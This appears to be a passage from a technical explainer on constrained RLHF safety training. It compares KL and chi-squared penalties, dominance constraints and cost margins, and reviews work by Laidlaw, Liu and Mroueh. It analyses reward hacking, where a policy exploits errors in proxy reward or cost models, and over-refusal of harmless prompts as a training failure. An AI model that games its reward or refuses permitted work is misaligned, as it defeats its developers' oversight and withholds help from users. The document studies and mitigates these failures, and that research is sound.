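$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1 .$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A response that training makes a thousand times as common therefore counts as about 7 in KL and 1,000 in chi-squared.

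| Change in harmful share | Minimum KL | Minimum chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 31% to 0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| From 0.001% to 10% | 0.83 | 1,000 |
| From 99% to 0 | 4.6 | 99 |

Chi-squared differs between the two changes that KL does not distinguish. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from 9.8 to 100 and then 1,000 as the exploits become rarer, while KL falls towards zero. But the last row shows that on prompts where the reference policy is nearly always harmful, chi-squared also penalizes repairing it much more than KL does, so it would worsen the conflict there.

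Laidlaw and colleagues derive the penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. They require the proxy reward to have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's responses, and they place no limit on how wrong it can be elsewhere. Let g be the gain in mean proxy reward over the reference policy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations:

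$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If the policy needed a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.25 standard deviations, which no longer rules out a loss. A more strongly correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem's objective subtracts a multiple of the square root of chi-squared, which makes the differences in the table smaller but doesn't change the ranking.

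The experimental evidence for language models is much weaker than the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger, more robust reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They tested each penalty at a range of coefficients, with five random seeds per setting.

| Penalty, at its best coefficient | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | 0.00 |
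| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse. The chi-squared results varied less than the KL results, but the difference in quality between the two is 0.13, less than the spread across the KL runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that chi-squared gives higher quality.

In the paper's other environments, it mattered more whether Laidlaw and colleagues penalized divergence in the policy's choices or in the situations it reached. In one simulation, a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes. Slightly lower doses at each step were close to the reference policy's choices but led to very different glucose levels over time. Penalizing divergence in the situations worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for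 language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work. They consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives the bound

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

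The term g² removes the part of the divergence that the proxy gain itself requires, so the policy is penalized only for the rest. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain and divergence both equal to 1, this raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method across several environments.

Both guarantees depend on ρ, which a developer has to estimate by comparing the proxy with trusted judgments. They could also apply to a cost model, with true harm in place of true reward. In the earlier example, where the cost model misjudged a politely worded harmful reply, the strict limit raised that reply from 1% to 15% of responses. The reply then contributed about 0.41 to the KL sum and 2.25 to the chi-squared sum. A chi-squared penalty would therefore have discouraged this failure more strongly, even though the cost model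 missed the harm.

### When strict dominance cancels training

A strict dominance constraint can make the reference policy the best policy, whatever the value of β. This happens when reward depends only on cost and never falls as cost rises, as in the four-reply example.

The proof is a short derivation. As *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* explains, dominance is equivalent to a comparison of quantiles. Here it means that every cost quantile of the trained policy is at or below the same quantile of the reference policy. Write the reward as r = f(c), where f never decreases. Then:

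1. Since Q_π(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1, f(Q_π(u)) ≤ f(Q_ref(u)). Averaging over u gives E_π[r] ≤ E_ref[r].
2. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for the reference policy, so E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_ref[r], with equality only when π = π_ref.

Lowering β can't raise the mean reward, because dominance alone limits it. The KL term only ensures that no other policy ties with the reference policy.

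Real responses rarely fit the condition exactly, so training can still improve helpfulness, as in the earlier example with better refusals. But under strict dominance, a policy can't gain reward by moving up the cost scale, even from a bare refusal to a safe and helpful answer.

Setting every negative cost to zero fixes this, because it treats all safe replies as equally harmless. In the four-reply example, strict dominance then limits only the two harmful replies, to 20% in total and 1% for catastrophic help. The best policy with β = 1 is as follows.

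| Reply | Reference policy | Dominance, original costs | Dominance, safe costs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Safe help | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| Harmful help | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Catastrophic help | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean reward | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.92 |

Mean reward rises by 0.71 with no increase in harm. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.33 nats, all of it from shifting probability among the safe replies.

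The cost model must now place the boundary between safe and unsafe responses accurately, which it can't learn from comparisons alone. If it scores some mildly harmful responses just below zero, the constraint won't prevent them from becoming more common. A cautious developer could treat costs as equal only below −1, for example, but the fine-tuned model would then have less freedom to replace refusals.

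RAD's relaxed constraint avoids this deadlock because it requires a positive total improvement over the reference policy. The reference policy can't improve on itself, so the trained policy has to move away from it. The RAD experiments therefore don't test the effect of requiring strict dominance.

### The distance that a margin requires

A required improvement in cost also sets a minimum distance from the reference policy. The minimum depends on how widely the reference policy's costs vary. If they vary little, low-cost responses are rare, and the policy has to change a lot to produce them regularly.

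Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a theorem for scores that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. This means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with a scale σ. Applied to costs, the theorem says that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})} .$$

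RAD with equal weights requires a total improvement of κ. If no cost quantile gets worse, the mean cost falls by at least κ, and rearranging the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This minimum follows from Mroueh's theorem. It also applies to an ordinary limit on mean cost set κ below the reference policy's mean. When costs are normally distributed, the minimum holds for RAD even if some quantiles get worse, and shifting the whole distribution down by κ achieves it exactly.

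The RAD experiments used κ = 10 and β = 0.1. The table shows the divergence this margin would require for different values of σ. The last column gives the approximate n at which best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence, using the formula log n − (n−1)/n.

| Scale σ of reference costs | Minimum KL | KL penalty at β = 0.1 | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 nats | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 20 |
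| 3 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 700 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 730,000 |

A margin that is easy to achieve with one cost model may therefore be nearly impossible with another, so a developer can't reuse κ = 10 without checking σ. Doubling the margin quadruples the minimum distance.

The required distance can be larger than even this minimum, because part of the variation in cost comes from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot change. If half of the variance comes from the prompts, and the variance of cost is the same for every prompt, the relevant σ² is halved and the minimum distance doubles.

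A margin on tail risk can require less movement from the reference model than an equal margin on mean cost. Suppose reference costs are normally distributed and the policy drops the worst 10% of responses, which gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats. The average cost of the policy's worst tenth is then about 0.69σ lower than the reference model's. Lowering the mean by the same amount would take at least 0.24 nats. A developer who mainly wants to prevent severe harm can therefore require a sizeable improvement in the tail without forcing the whole model to change.

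However, a policy can meet the outcome constraint with little divergence from the reference and still become less helpful. Mroueh proves that best-of-n sampling improves or preserves every quantile of the score it selects for. Choosing the response with the lower cost from two reference responses therefore satisfies strict dominance, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats. In the four-reply example, this cuts the share of harmful replies from 20% to 4%, but refusals rise from 50% to 75% and mean reward drops from 1.21 to 0.54.

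The minimum also relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption. If mistaken costs form a heavy lower tail, a policy can meet the margin with almost no divergence by occasionally producing outputs with those mistaken costs. A model that reaches a large margin with surprisingly little divergence is therefore worth checking for such outputs.

### Signs of conflict during training

These results suggest several warning signs. They follow from the theory, and a real run can show the same patterns for other reasons.

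| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps rising while mean cost stays level | The policy can't reach the limit | Prompts on which the reference policy is almost always harmful, and the lowest costs among its responses |
| Reward stays at the reference policy's level, with KL near zero | A dominance constraint leaves nothing to gain | Whether reward rises with cost among reference responses |
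| Reward falls to the reference policy's level, with KL well above zero | The policy is trading helpfulness for safety | Results with a slightly looser limit |
| Refusals of harmless prompts increase | Refusing is the easiest way to lower cost | False alarms in the cost model, and how often the reference policy refuses |

The multiplier can rise for several reasons. The limit may be impossible to meet under any penalty. In the four-reply example, no reply has a cost below −2, so no policy can lower the mean cost by more than 1.37. The limit may also be possible to meet in principle but not with a particular training formula, as with the cost floor that Safe RLHF's split KL term creates. Or the policy may just need more time, as seems to have been the case in Safe RLHF-V.

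The KL penalty can contribute to refusals even when the cost model is accurate. When training removes harmful responses, the penalty favours replacing them with the harmless responses the reference policy gives. In the four-reply example, removing both harmful replies and keeping the reference proportions of the other two would make 62.5% of responses refusals. With the reward included, refusals fall to 50% at β = 4, 18% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.5. Raising β to make the model safer may therefore make it refuse more.

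Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, reports a healthier run. The first round shifted responses towards lower costs, and the second reduced the number with costs above zero. The third moved responses mainly towards higher rewards, while most stayed harmless. The constraint seems to have allowed the model to become more helpful once it was safe enough.

Developers can check for some conflicts before training by sampling reference responses to each prompt. The sample gives a rough estimate of the harmful share p, and −log(1−p) is the minimum KL distance needed to remove the harm. If all 100 sampled responses to a prompt are harmful, the true share is probably above 97%, and removing the harm would take at least 3.5 nats. For a constraint with a margin, the same sample gives an estimate of σ, and its lowest costs suggest whether the margin is realistic.

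### Remedies and what they give up

Lowering β reduces the penalty for moving away from a harmful reference policy, but it also weakens the protection against errors in the reward and cost models. For example, if β is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, a reward advantage of about 0.24 points is enough to increase a rare harm from 0.1% to 10% of responses, half the advantage required before. Lowering β also can't make an impossible margin achievable.

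A developer could lower β only on the prompts where the conflict occurs, much as Xu and colleagues gave each task its own KL limit. The full penalty would still protect most of the model's behaviour. But if those prompts came from attacks, the penalty would be weakest where people are trying to make the model misbehave, and any errors in the cost model would matter more there.

**Choosing a safer reference policy** reduces the KL needed to satisfy the constraint. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers might reduce the share of harmful answers on difficult prompts from 99% to 50%, and the minimum KL needed to eliminate them would then fall from 4.6 nats to 0.69. This takes extra data, and the new reference policy may have lost some of the original's abilities. Safe RLHF resets the reference policy each round, which has a similar benefit but allows the model to drift further from where it started.

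A safer reference policy makes a dominance constraint stricter, because the trained policy has to match a better standard at every cost level. The developer can avoid this by using the safer model as the reference for the KL penalty and the original model's costs as the reference for the dominance constraint. This takes little extra memory, because the developer needs to store only the original model's cost distribution.

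Suppose a safer version of the four-reply policy refuses 70% of the time, gives safe help 28% of the time and gives harmful help 2% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.62. If both the KL penalty and the constraint use this safer policy as their reference, strict dominance on the original costs prevents training from changing it. If the constraint uses the original reference policy instead, training with β = 1 raises mean reward to 1.08, with 50% refusals and 8% harmful replies. That harmful share is below the original policy's 20% but four times the safer policy's 2%. The first line of the dominance proof still applies, so mean reward can't exceed the original policy's 1.21.

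**Loosening the threshold** directly gives up some safety, and how much it helps depends on the source of the conflict. If a margin is too large, halving it reduces the minimum KL divergence by three quarters. If the reference policy is harmful 99% of the time on a prompt, relaxing the limit from 1% to 5% reduces the minimum only from 4.5 nats to 4.2. Here, a safer reference policy would help much more. Reward targets can also be too demanding, as the experiments with constrained RLHF showed.

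When refusals increase, it makes sense to check the cost model before changing β or the threshold. If the model wrongly flags harmless answers, a lower β will make the policy even less likely to produce them, because a given difference in cost then has a larger effect on the odds. A looser threshold will bring back some of those answers, along with some that really are harmful.
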